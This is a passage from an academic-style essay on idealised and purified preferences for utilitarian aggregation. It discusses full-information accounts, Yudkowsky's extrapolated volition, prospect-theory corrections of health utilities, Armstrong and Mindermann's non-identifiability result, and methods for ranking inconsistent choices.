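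The woman with the ornament boxes has no false beliefs of this kind, because she can see every ball. If she reasons carefully, she might realize that her preferences conflict, but she might still not know which one to give up.

Preferences about risk are harder to idealise, because full information would remove the risk. The gamble in the first Allais choice could use 100 numbered tickets. If the relevant facts include which ticket will be drawn, an informed person prefers the gamble for 33 of the tickets, is indifferent for 66 and prefers the sure $2,400 for one. Her choice does not show how she ranks the gamble against the sure sum without knowing the draw, so we cannot measure her vNM utilities from it. The planner therefore has to tell her everything about the prizes but not the result of the draw. Harsanyi allows for something similar when he treats a well-informed view of the future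 as a list of possible scenarios, each with a reasonable probability.

A person informed in this way may still make the Allais choices. The problem already states the prizes and probabilities, and many of Slovic and Tversky's subjects kept their choices after reading arguments on both sides. If Buchak is right, their reasoning may contain no mistake for more careful thought to correct.

Becoming a better person could even make someone's preferences violate independence. A commenter on the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagines two agents, one who wants the universe turned into paperclips and one who wants it turned into staples. If they fight over it, each has a 30% chance of success. Someone who won't make either agent worse off cannot hand victory to one of them, but she can toss a coin, which raises each agent's chance to 50%. She therefore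 prefers the toss to both of its possible results, which independence forbids. Broome might treat winning a fair toss as a different outcome from being handed the victory, but without a redescription like this, a growing concern for fairness would take her further from the axioms.

Preferences can also have gaps even with full information. Harsanyi describes Peter, a gifted young man choosing between mathematics and history. Peter might misjudge his abilities, how long his interest will last or his chances of finding a job, and his informed preference would correct these errors. Harsanyi writes that someone who has answered every question about the facts and about what is desirable must still decide whether to prefer one option, prefer the other or be indifferent. He does not consider that Peter might do none of these. If Raz is right about careers, Peter could know everything relevant and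 still have no preference, even if historians were then offered slightly higher pay.

One could avoid these problems by making coherence part of the ideal. Harsanyi calls satisfying the axioms a "rather natural rationality requirement" on each person's preferences. The forum post assumes that everyone's preferences satisfy them. When a reader points out that humans' preferences do not, another replies that extrapolation would presumably come first and produce rational preferences.

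This reply assumes what a utilitarian needed to show. If we define careful reasoning to include satisfying the axioms, informed preferences will be coherent, but that doesn't settle whether each person has exactly one set of them. Peter could become coherent by ranking either career above the other or ranking them equally, and the woman with the boxes could do so by reversing any one of her three preferences.

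### One mind and many lives

Railton's adviser may have to compare many possible lives. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asked how one person could know what they are all like. If the adviser only reads about them, he may miss what it is like to live them. If he lives them one after another, his memories of earlier lives will alter his experience of later ones. A man who remembers life in a big city cannot experience an isolated religious community as someone who has never known anything else. He could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but the shock of recovering them might distort his judgement.

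Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that the problem is more basic than memory, because what someone can appreciate depends on her character. A timid person may be unable to grasp the appeal of a reckless life while she remains timid. If we change her until she can appreciate every life, it is no longer clear why her new wishes should have authority for the person she was.

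These objections matter less for everyday corrections. Nobody needs to experience many lives to know that Ron would prefer the medicine that works. Harsanyi suggests using a person's other preferences, and the preferences of people with relevant experience, as practical guides. If most people who are familiar with a benefit value it highly, we can usually assume that the person would too, unless something prevents her from enjoying it.

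Peter might likewise need an adviser who understands only the two careers he is considering. But if each pair of lives has its own adviser, their verdicts may be inconsistent. One adviser might rank history above mathematics, another mathematics above music, and a third music above history, each with the experience best suited to that comparison. A utilitarian who answers Sobel this way therefore has less reason to expect the verdicts to produce an ordering.

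### The order of learning

Harsanyi uses the term "transmutation" for coming to value for its own sake something one first wanted as a means. An engineering student might learn mathematics for his calculations and end up fascinated by it. This could happen to Peter while he is gathering information about his careers. If he starts with a year of mathematics, he may become absorbed in it and find the archives dull afterwards, and the opposite may happen if he starts with the archives. He could therefore learn the same facts in either order and end up with different preferences.

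Harsanyi argues that informed people can differ only in their innate drives, life experiences and social influences, because the correct information is the same for everyone. But acquiring the information is itself an experience. Yudkowsky makes a related point when he also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who takes years to learn how to design an AI. Small accidents during those years would probably lead Fred to different designs.

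The choice of starting point can matter just as much. De Vita describes a boy in north-eastern Brazil who has to work instead of attending school, and who may well rank extra income above education. A planner could imagine telling him everything school would do for him, or imagine him growing up where every child went to school. The different childhood might increase how much he values education far more than the information would, but it would also change much more of who he is.

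One response is to let people decide how their own preferences should be extrapolated. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would consider the wishes that a person would want it to consider. This does not always determine a single procedure. A religious woman might want to reflect with the help of scripture, and might approve of that method even more after years of using it. If she had spent those years reading sceptics, she might approve of their method instead. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be several stable endpoints, each best by its own standard, and does not mind which one we reach as long as life there is good.

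Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* that reasonable ways of idealising a person may produce different sets of values, and that there may be no further fact about which set is truly hers. At some point, she may have to decide what she values instead of discovering it.

Longer reflection can also make people disagree more. In the forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong argues that the more we extrapolate, the harder it becomes to find agreement. A commenter replies that we should find what people agree on first and extrapolate afterwards. The order could change the result. Two neighbours might both want a dam because they wrongly believe it would prevent floods. If we start from their shared aim and then correct their belief, we might recommend a flood wall. If we extrapolate each of them first, one might come to care most about keeping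 the river wild and oppose both projects.

### Whether a better self can speak for her

A person may not recognise her extrapolated self. If that self had absorbed the experience of thousands of lives, it might find her actual concerns childish. Railton's adviser is supposed to consider what he would want in the actual person's place, so he need not want her to share his refined tastes. But what he has learnt may have changed his idea of what is worth wanting for anyone.

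Yudkowsky gives human helpers a stricter rule than he gives his AI. He thinks that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final. A human planner who followed this rule could correct Ron's belief about the medicine, but not the Allais choices of someone who kept them after understanding the case for independence.

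David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We trust measurements made in good light because they are more likely to reveal a length that is already there. Similarly, if some things were good independently of what we want, full information might help us detect them. But a subjectivist holds that things are good for people because people want them, so she has no independent fact to detect. If she idealises only because her theory would otherwise imply that the wrong medicine is good for Ron, her reason looks ad hoc.

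Regan had put a similar question to Harsanyi. Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, but does not know that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Correcting Jones serves his actual aim of seeing Brown. But if deliberation would change a person's ultimate aims, Regan asks how it benefits that person to satisfy aims they do not have while frustrating the ones they do. The new aims may also be harder to achieve. A preference theorist could reply that people enjoy life more when they satisfy informed preferences. But this would make enjoyment the real good, and philosophers adopted preference theories partly because they rejected that view.

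A subjectivist can reply that people want things under some description, and sometimes the description is false. A woman who longs to marry her old sweetheart may be picturing a marriage they could never have. Better information lets her respond to the marriage they would actually have, and this gives us a reason to inform her even if nothing is good independently of what people want.

This seems a good answer to Enoch about information. It does less to justify changing a person's character, although Fred's actual wish to stop hating people somewhat supports doing so. It also gives no reason to make their preferences coherent. If Peter fully understands what life as a mathematician or a historian would be like, his lack of a preference between them is already a response to the real options.

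### Adding people with several endpoints

If a person has more than one endpoint, a utilitarian has more than one set of utilities for her. Suppose a college can fund a post in mathematics or one in history, and Peter will take whichever it funds. Nora, a future colleague, would gain 3 if the post were in mathematics. Peter would end up valuing the mathematics post 6 more than the history post if he studied mathematics first, but 4 less if he studied history first. We assume for now that these numbers are on a common scale.

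The planner could choose one endpoint, but her choice would then decide the result, since mathematics wins by 9 at one endpoint and loses by 1 at the other. She could pick the endpoint nearest to Peter's present views, but that favours whatever he happened to encounter first. She could ask Peter to choose, as Carlsmith's view suggests. That seems fairer, though Peter may find it as hard to choose between two future selves as between two careers.

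She could instead average the endpoints. The average gain from mathematics is (6 − 4)/2 = 1, so with Nora's 3 it wins by 4. If each endpoint satisfies the vNM axioms, the average does too, so Peter gets a complete ordering whether or not his endpoints agree. The planner must decide how much each endpoint counts. If the one that favours mathematics has weight p, the total is

6p − 4(1 − p) + 3 = 10p − 1,

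so mathematics wins whenever p is above 0.1. She must also compare the strength of preferences across Peter's possible selves, which is as difficult as comparing different people. If she multiplied the utilities at the history endpoint by 4, his preferences there would be the same but his loss would be 16. With equal weights, the average would then be −5, and history would win by 2.

Averaging can also favour something that Peter would not choose at either endpoint. Suppose the college could offer a joint post.

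| Post | If he studies mathematics first | If he studies history first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Joint | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| History | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The joint post has the highest average but comes second at both endpoints. If the planner simply does not know which endpoint Peter will reach, choosing the joint post is a sensible hedge, and p is the probability that he reaches the one that favours mathematics. The choice is harder to defend if Carlsmith is right that there is no fact about which endpoint contains Peter's real values, because p is then not a probability.

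The remaining possibility is to count only the preferences that all of Peter's endpoints share, treating the endpoints like the functions in a multi-utility representation. As with Carol and David's house, the totals have opposite signs (9 and −1), so society leaves the two original posts unranked. The planner does not need to decide how to weight the endpoints. But adding an endpoint can only remove comparisons, so a single eccentric course of reflection may leave Peter with almost no preferences.

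She might therefore ignore a small minority of endpoints, but this can bring back cycles. Suppose a person has 20 endpoints, which rank 20 options. Each endpoint follows the order of the same list but starts at a different option, returning to the top after the last. Nineteen of the 20 endpoints rank each option above the next one on the list, and 19 rank the last option above the first. A rule that adopted every pairwise ranking shared by 95% of endpoints would give this person a cycle, although every endpoint is an ordering.

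Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open when it cannot predict what people would want. The college could do this by delaying the post until Peter had tried both subjects. But delay would leave the office empty, and Nora might prefer either post to that.

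## Separating preferences from mistakes

Many economists try to identify the preferences a person already has but does not always act on, rather than extrapolate to those she would have if she changed. They treat each choice as the result of a preference and an error, then estimate the error and remove it. Hausman calls this preference purification.

In 1990 Kahneman and two economists gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. They offered other students a choice between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. If we suppose that giving something up counts 2.28 times as much as getting it, we can remove this effect by dividing the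 sellers' figure by 2.28, which gives $3.12, the same as the choosers' figure. But we could instead suppose that people undervalue what they don't yet own, and multiply the choosers' figure by 2.28 to get the sellers' $7.12. We can't tell from the prices alone which group made a mistake, if either did.

### Correcting the value of a health state

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose a correction that doctors could use. Health economists often use a standard gamble to measure how bad a condition is. A patient chooses between living with the condition and a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her. The interviewer varies p until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at p = 0.9, and full health has utility 1 and death 0, expected utility theory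 gives the condition a utility of 0.9, by the same calculation that gave Bangkok 3/4.

Bleichrodt and colleagues use prospect theory to describe how she arrived at her answer. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses count λ times as much as equal gains, and people respond to a probability p as if it were a weight w(p):

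w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25, and γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, each weight would equal the probability. With these lower values, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. (For money, a gain of x also has a value of x^0.88, but the health calculation works directly with utilities and doesn't need this.)

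The condition stays fixed while the interviewer varies the gamble, so we assume that the patient takes the condition as her reference point. Let u be the utility of the condition.

1. Full health is a gain of 1 − u, and death is a loss of u. Staying as she is counts as 0.
2. She is indifferent, so the weighted gain and the weighted loss cancel out: w⁺(p)·(1 − u) − λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u = 0. The signs on w mark the weights for gains and losses.
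3. Solving for u gives u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)).
4. For the 0.9 chance of full health, w⁺(0.9) = 0.938 / (0.938 + 0.245)^1.639 = 0.712. For the 0.1 chance of death, w⁻(0.1) = 0.204 / (0.204 + 0.930)^1.449 = 0.170.
5. Therefore u = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25·0.170) = 0.65.

Correcting only the probabilities would give 0.81, and correcting only for loss aversion would give 0.80.

The correction can change who gets treated. Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years by multiplying the years someone lives by the utility of her health. Ten years with the condition count as 9 healthy years before the correction and 6.5 after it, so curing the patient for ten years adds 1 healthy year before the correction and 3.5 after it. If the same money could give someone else two more healthy years, treating that person would add more quality-adjusted life years before the correction, but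 curing the patient would add more after it.

Bleichrodt and colleagues treat u as the patient's preference, and λ and the weighting of probabilities as errors. Her answer alone doesn't justify this, because being indifferent at 0.9 violates none of the vNM axioms. They rely instead on the claims that prospect theory describes how people answer such questions and that expected utility is "the right normative model for decision under uncertainty" (quoted by Infante and colleagues). Bleichrodt and colleagues would prefer to interview the patient and let her reconsider any inconsistent answers. The formula is for cases where nobody can do this, such as when a doctor has only an unconscious patient's old survey responses.

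### Testing the correction

A successful correction should make different methods of measurement agree. The main alternative to the standard gamble is the time trade-off, which involves no risk. If someone thinks 16 healthy years are as good as 20 years with a condition, the condition gets a value of 16/20 = 0.8. Standard gambles usually produce higher values than time trade-offs. In *QALYs without bias*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured loss aversion, probability weighting and the value placed on later years of life separately for each of 99 students. After they corrected both methods, the two no longer differed significantly for any of the three health states.

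This agreement doesn't show that the students made mistakes. Even if people reasonably hate to lose what they have, removing the effect of that attitude from both methods could make their results agree. Lipman and colleagues don't claim that loss aversion is irrational.

The correction also depends on the patient's reference point. If it is death, both full health and the condition are gains. If it is full health, both death and the condition are losses, and λ cancels out.

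| Assumption | Formula | Utility of the condition if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p | 0.90 |
| Reference point is full health | 1 − w⁻(1 − p) | 0.83 |
| Reference point is death | w⁺(p) | 0.71 |
| Reference point is the condition | w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)) | 0.65 |

*Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) compared these corrections using 45 healthy people's answers about six states of rheumatoid arthritis. Taking death as the reference point gave the closest match to the time trade-off. The researchers still preferred the last formula, because they thought loss aversion made people too reluctant to give up years of life in the time trade-off as well. They may be right, and Stiggelbout and Van Osch later found that people most often took the condition as their reference point. But if researchers can set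 aside a mismatch between two methods on theoretical grounds, a match between the methods is weaker evidence for the theory.

Other tests raise doubts about the rest of the model. *The internal consistency of the standard gamble* (2003) compared five ways of adjusting people's answers, and only a correction for loss aversion without probability weighting made them more consistent. In money experiments, *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* found that the vast majority of participants subtracted a supposed loss from the sum they had just received, so they were not treating it as a loss. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, defend loss aversion against claims that it disappears when stakes are small. Even if loss aversion is common, Tversky and Kahneman's figures came from 25 graduate students choosing between money gambles.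 A patient with no loss aversion but the usual probability weights should have a corrected utility of 0.81, so applying their loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 to her would make her condition look much worse than she thinks it is.

Suppose, however, that the patient really has these weights and this degree of loss aversion. Someone who accepts Buchak's theory would call the weighting of probabilities a rational attitude to risk. They would still remove its effect when measuring how bad the condition is, because a patient's caution about gambles is not part of her illness. With w⁺ as the risk function, Buchak's theory gives the condition a utility of 0.71. So when nobody faces risk, a planner may have good reason to use a utility below 0.90, whether or not the patient made a mistake.

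When treatment is risky, it matters whether the patient's caution is a mistake. Suppose an operation offers an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. A doctor who maximises expected utility with the corrected figure of 0.65 will operate, since 0.8 is greater. But the patient said she would need a 90% chance. Operating spares her the consequences of her caution if it was a mistake, but if it was a settled preference, the doctor has exposed her to a risk of death that she would have refused.

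### The agent inside

Infante and colleagues ask what mistake a person with such probability weights has supposedly made. Prospect theory can explain the Allais choices because raising a probability from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, about ten times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%. Someone with these weights chooses as if she had misjudged the probabilities, but the experimenter has just told her what they are, and she could presumably repeat them correctly. Although expected utility theory is roughly right about what people choose, it does not follow that they try to calculate expected utilities and make errors.

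Purification also assumes that people have coherent preferences, which the errors distort. Infante and colleagues argue that economists in effect imagine an inner rational agent who reasons perfectly but must act through a faulty psychology. Psychologists can explain how attention and memory produce a choice, but they have no account of how this inner agent forms its preferences.

Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. He knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts do not settle which is better overall, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent food without making any error of reasoning. His choices would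 then depend on the display just as Joe's do. If we insisted that a rational person must rank the two foods, SuperReasoner might have to invent a ranking, from which we would learn nothing about what Joe already prefers.

They do not object to every correction. Some people buy their electricity on a complicated tariff when another supplier would charge less for the same amount. We can safely call this a mistake because we can rank the tariffs by price without asking what the customer thinks of them. There is no such ranking for cake and fruit, or for a mug and $5.

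Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest reading of the health correction, which they call regularisation. An economist who maps unemployment may have to assign one address to someone with two homes, without believing that the person has only one. Similarly, a doctor who wants to use expected utility could adjust a patient's answers to fit the theory, without claiming to have found the patient's true preferences. This reading is more honest, but a utilitarian who adds up regularised preferences has to admit that they partly reflect her own adjustments.

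Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance but occasionally binges on sugar and deeply regrets it afterwards. We can infer that he would choose fruit if he were fully rational, because we know what matters most to him. Hausman does not defend the formula of Bleichrodt and colleagues, which he considers question-begging. He also thinks the Allais choices are a misleading test, because some theories of rational choice permit them.

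In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer by changing the story slightly. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he stands in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted being able to afford only the fruit. Asking him which mood reflects his true self does not help if his answer also depends on his mood. Hausman's inference seems sound for a man who regrets the cake wherever we ask him, but the revised Joe has no such stable view to recover.

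### Coherence without an inner agent

A 2022 defence of purification relies on structural rationality. On this view, which Broome has done most to develop, a person's rationality depends on how her attitudes fit together, not on how she came to have them. For example, she must not have contradictory beliefs or intransitive preferences, and she must intend whatever she believes is necessary for her aims. Her purified preferences are those of an imagined version of her who meets all such requirements but is otherwise as similar to her as possible, and the defence doesn't require this version to exist inside her.

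Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and knows that the choice is up to him, but intends to choose cake. He could make these attitudes consistent by intending to choose fruit instead or by giving up his intention to stay healthy, and it is not obvious which change is smaller. The problem is clearer for the woman with the ornament boxes, because no single reversal seems to change her less than the others.

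The defence answers part of this difficulty by treating purified preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person. We can then use other evidence too, such as the common knowledge that health usually makes people's lives better. That evidence favours fruit for Joe. But this approach does not help with the boxes, and a preference utilitarian cannot accept it because she takes preferences to be more than evidence.

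Structural rationality also supports a different correction of the patient's answer. If she has said only that she is indifferent at 0.9, it requires no change. If she has also given the condition a value of 0.7 in a time trade-off, her answers conflict on the usual assumption that every year of life counts equally. The closest consistent version of her might give the condition a utility of 0.7, 0.9 or something in between. Correcting the utility to 0.65 would require a theory of how she went wrong as well as a requirement that she be consistent.

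*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* (2022) presents the problem as an impossibility result. Economists have usually wanted to respect people's choices (consumer sovereignty) and to assign people preferences that stay the same across contexts (normative context-independence). These principles are compatible if people's choices also stay the same across contexts. But suppose a student would ask $7.12 for a mug as a seller and value it at $3.12 as a chooser. Respecting both choices would give the mug two values for her, which normative context-independence rules out.

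Economists who purify preferences keep context-independence and give up some of the sovereignty. The paper argues that context-independence is hard to justify once people's behaviour depends on context, and suggests that there may be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent choices. We can still correct mistakes in particular cases, such as the electricity customer's, where we have a reason to prefer one of her conflicting choices.

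### Opposite preferences behind the same choices

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that no amount of observation is enough to separate people's preferences from their errors. They were asking how an AI system could learn what people want from what they do, but their argument applies to any observer.

Suppose Vera takes tea instead of coffee 88% of the time. Under the logistic rule for noisy choices,

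P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·(u(tea) − u(coffee)))),

where k measures how reliably she acts on her preferences. If u(tea) = 2, u(coffee) = 0 and k = 1, the formula gives 88%. Vera prefers tea and sometimes slips. But if u(tea) = 0, u(coffee) = 2 and k = −1, it also gives 88%. Vera now prefers coffee and usually picks what she likes less. Offering her more drinks won't help. If we reverse the sign of every utility and of k, every prediction stays the same.

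The general result does not depend on this formula. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her wants and the decision rule that turns them into behaviour. Whatever she does, we can attribute any wants to her, as long as we choose a decision rule that turns those wants into that behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account that fits isn't enough to identify a person's preferences, so we can't reject the second account of Vera just because it seems needlessly complicated. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. A program for the true account of a person needs only a few more instructions to reverse all her wants and make her decision rule reverse them back.

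Some absurd accounts are also about as simple as any account can be. We could say that Vera wants only to do exactly what she does and always succeeds, or that she wants nothing and acts by reflex. Either account can be written as a program that produces her behaviour, plus a few extra instructions. No account that fits can be much shorter, because its decision rule, applied to the wants it assigns to Vera, must reproduce all her behaviour. A realistic account must also separate the parts of her behaviour that come from her tastes from those that come from forgetfulness, habit or loss aversion. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be more complicated than the absurd ones.

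This last step is plausible but not proven. A program's length also depends on the programming language, so the realistic account might be the shortest in some languages. But if we chose a language for that reason, we would already be assuming which account was right.

Purification is still possible despite this result, but it requires assumptions as well as people's answers. Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that patients generally try to get what they value, and that prospect theory describes how they fall short. With such a model, more answers help, and Lipman and colleagues could estimate each student's weights separately. But those answers could never show that the weights were errors. Few would dispute that people generally try to get what they value, since without that assumption we could not tell whether giving Vera tea would add to or subtract from the utilitarian's total. Calling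 her caution an error is far more controversial.

### Evidence from outside the choices

We can sometimes use facts about the world to identify an error with very few assumptions. Infante and colleagues describe Kőszegi and Rabin's method for inferring a person's beliefs from her bets. Suppose she prefers a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads to one that pays $100 with a known probability of 70%. If she wants the best chance of the money, she must think heads is more than 70% likely. If the coin is fair, she has made a mistake, and we can work out what she would have chosen with the correct belief. We don't need to know how cautious she is, because both bets have the same prizes.

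Brain measurements could help in other cases. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes that two models of decision-making may predict the same choices but different brain activity, so a scan could distinguish them. In one model of addiction, a person weighs her long-run interests against an immediate desire, and seeing the drug makes her give less weight to her long-run interests. Brain activity might show when this happens. But as Zhu argues, no measurement can establish that her long-run interests are the ones that should count.

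If we show a person that her preferences conflict, her response can help us tell whether one of them was a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage examined his own preferences this way after making the usual choices in Allais's original problem, with prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000 in place of 1 million and 5 million. He imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets and saw that in each pair the options differed only if one of the first eleven tickets came up. In that case, he would be choosing between $500,000 for certain and a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, so he reversed his second preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

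Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had only added a third choice and used it to settle the other two. Someone else could start from the second pair, feel confident that the larger prize is worth a slightly smaller chance of winning, and reverse the first preference instead. Savage had also already accepted the axioms as requirements of rationality. His revision shows what he came to prefer, but we can't use it to correct someone who has not made the same revision.

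Revisions are most informative when people who start with different answers settle on the same one and keep it later in another context. Participants should also be free to reject the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's were. Even then, we have to assume that people's considered judgements are a better guide to what they want than their first responses, because someone who always chose what she liked less might also revise in the wrong direction, and nothing she said could prove otherwise. This assumption is much easier to accept than the assumption that everyone is really an expected-utility maximiser.

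The interview that Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend could therefore do more than their formula. An interviewer could tell the patient that, on the usual calculation, her answer implies that ten years with the condition are as good as nine healthy ones, and ask whether that seems right. If she says that seven healthy years would be closer, a planner can use 0.7 without an estimate of λ. The interviewer could then ask separately about the operation. If she still refuses a 20% risk of death after thinking it over, her answer about the seven years gives her doctor no reason to overrule her.

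## Deriving a ranking from inconsistent choices

A planner often has only a record of what someone chose, with no chance to interview her and no agreed account of her errors. Economists have several methods for deriving a ranking from such a record alone, but these can produce different rankings. Suppose the woman with the ornament boxes takes A when offered A and B, B when offered B and C, C when offered A and C, and A when offered all three.

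### Never overruling a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The woman never chooses B when A is available, so A ranks above B. She never chooses C when B is available, so B ranks above C. But she chose C when offered only A and C, and A when offered all three, so A and C remain unranked.

The resulting relation has no cycles if the record includes a choice from every finite set of options. Suppose there were a cycle, with each option in some list ranked above the next and the last ranked above the first. The person must have chosen something from the set of all these options. Whatever she chose, the option ranked just above it was also available, so by the rule she could not have chosen it. In the ornament case, the choice from all three boxes breaks the cycle. If she had chosen B, the rule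 would have ranked B above C and C above A, but would not have ranked A and B against each other.

This relation has no cycles, but it is not transitive: A ranks above B and B above C, but A does not rank above C. No set of utility functions can represent such a relation, so Danan and colleagues' theorem about people with gaps in their preferences does not cover her. The planner could add the missing comparison, but this would overrule her choice of C over A. If the planner only needs to choose for her, the relation may be enough. Schenone (2024) notes in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* that such a relation always has maximal elements, so some option has nothing ranked above it. Among the three boxes, that option is A.

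Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without overruling a choice. A ranking overrules a choice if it places some available option above the one the person chose. A rule that never does this can place x above y only if the person never chose y when x was available, which is Bernheim and Rangel's condition. They want to respect choices "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". A utilitarian who values choices only as evidence of preference or well-being has less reason to avoid overruling them.

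The planner must also decide what counts as the same option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A car's colour would, so it is part of the option, but the time when the person chooses would not, so it is a circumstance of the choice. If her choices conflict across circumstances, the rule leaves the options unranked. Suppose a student who owns a mug would sell it for no less than $7.12, but if offered either the mug or money, would take any sum above $3.12. The rule ranks the mug above $3 and below $8, but does not rank it against $5.

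Other options can affect a choice by providing information. Schenone recalls Luce and Raiffa's diner, who prefers chicken to steak tartare but chooses the steak when the menu also has frog legs, because frog legs suggest a good kitchen. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank the chicken against the steak unless the planner describes the options in more detail, even though the diner may know which he wants in each kind of restaurant.

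### Checking each choice against every third option

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, uses only choices between pairs. He assumes that the person has a true ordering, which her mistakes obscure. In the transitive core, x ranks at least as high as y if and only if two conditions hold for every option z:

- If she ranks z at least as high as x, she also ranks z at least as high as y.
- If she ranks y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z.

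To test A against B, we can use C as z. The woman prefers C to A but does not rank C at least as high as B, so the first condition fails. The other two comparisons fail in the same way, so the transitive core ranks none of the boxes.

This result follows from three modest requirements. The ranking must be transitive, must not depend on the options' names, and must not place x at least as high as y unless the person does. Suppose a method ranked A over B. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the woman's pairwise choices form the same cycle, so the method must also rank B over C and C over A. By transitivity, it then ranks B over A, which contradicts her choice. Any method that ranks the boxes must therefore use information beyond these three choices or violate one of the requirements.

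The transitive core is more informative when conflicts are rare. Suppose someone's choices among ten options follow a single ordering in 44 of the 45 pairs, but she picks the tenth option over the first. Each of her choices then belongs to a cycle, so a planner who discarded all such choices would have nothing left. The transitive core still ranks the eight middle options, but it leaves the first option unranked against everything, even though she chose it over all eight.

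The transitive core can also reveal preferences that don't show up in pairwise choices. Suppose someone likes sweeter tea but cannot taste a difference of 10 grams of sugar or less. She is indifferent between 10 and 15 grams and between 15 and 22, but prefers 22 to 10. The transitive core ranks 15 above 10 because she prefers the 22-gram cup to the 10-gram cup but not to the 15-gram cup. It ranks 22 above 15 because she prefers 22 to 10 but does not prefer 15 to 10. Nishimura proves that the transitive core recovers the full ordering for people like her as long as the options range widely enough.

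He also shows that the transitive core is the only method that satisfies six axioms, including the requirements about names and about not contradicting her choices. Another requires a method to keep any preference that is not part of a cycle. The transitive core sets a comparison aside if a single third option conflicts with it, so it suits a planner who thinks ranking two options wrongly is worse than leaving them unranked.

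The uniqueness result assumes that the person has compared every pair. If some comparisons are missing, no method satisfies all six axioms. In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) represent a person's preferences with two relations instead of one. The first is transitive and contains only the comparisons she finds easy. The second contains her choices from every pair and may have cycles. A utilitarian could count only the easy comparisons, but pairwise choices alone do not show which ones are easy.

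Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok's *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (2018) looks for the largest part of a person's preferences over lotteries that is transitive, satisfies independence and coheres with the rest. This part cannot include either of the Allais choices, because independence would then require the opposite of the person's choice in the other pair. It therefore leaves both pairs unranked, even if the person has firm preferences in each. Bernheim and Rangel's rule keeps both choices, because they concern different lotteries and do not conflict directly, but the resulting ranking violates independence.

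### The nearest ordering

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ordering closest to a person's choices. For each possible ordering, they count, for each recorded choice, the available options that the ordering ranks above the one she chose. They call these swaps, because each such option would have to change places with the chosen one to make the choice consistent with the ordering. The method selects the ordering with the fewest swaps in total.

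| Ordering | A from A and B | B from B and C | C from A and C | A from all three | Total swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The method selects the ranking A, B, C. Without the choice from all three boxes, this ranking would tie with B, C, A and with C, A, B, because each would require one swap.

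The swaps index is the smallest total divided by the number of choices, in this case 1/4. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest using it to judge how far to trust the selected ordering. They also prove that the method recovers a person's true ordering if, for every pair of options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse one when both are available. Many models of random error satisfy this condition. When A and C were both available, the woman chose each once, so the condition narrowly fails and the theorem does not support ranking A above C.

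The condition can also fail when a person overlooks good options. If the best box is on a high shelf and she rarely notices it, the method may rank it last. Lu and Netzer extend the result to consumers choosing quantities of goods, and find that a similar condition holds in some models but not others.

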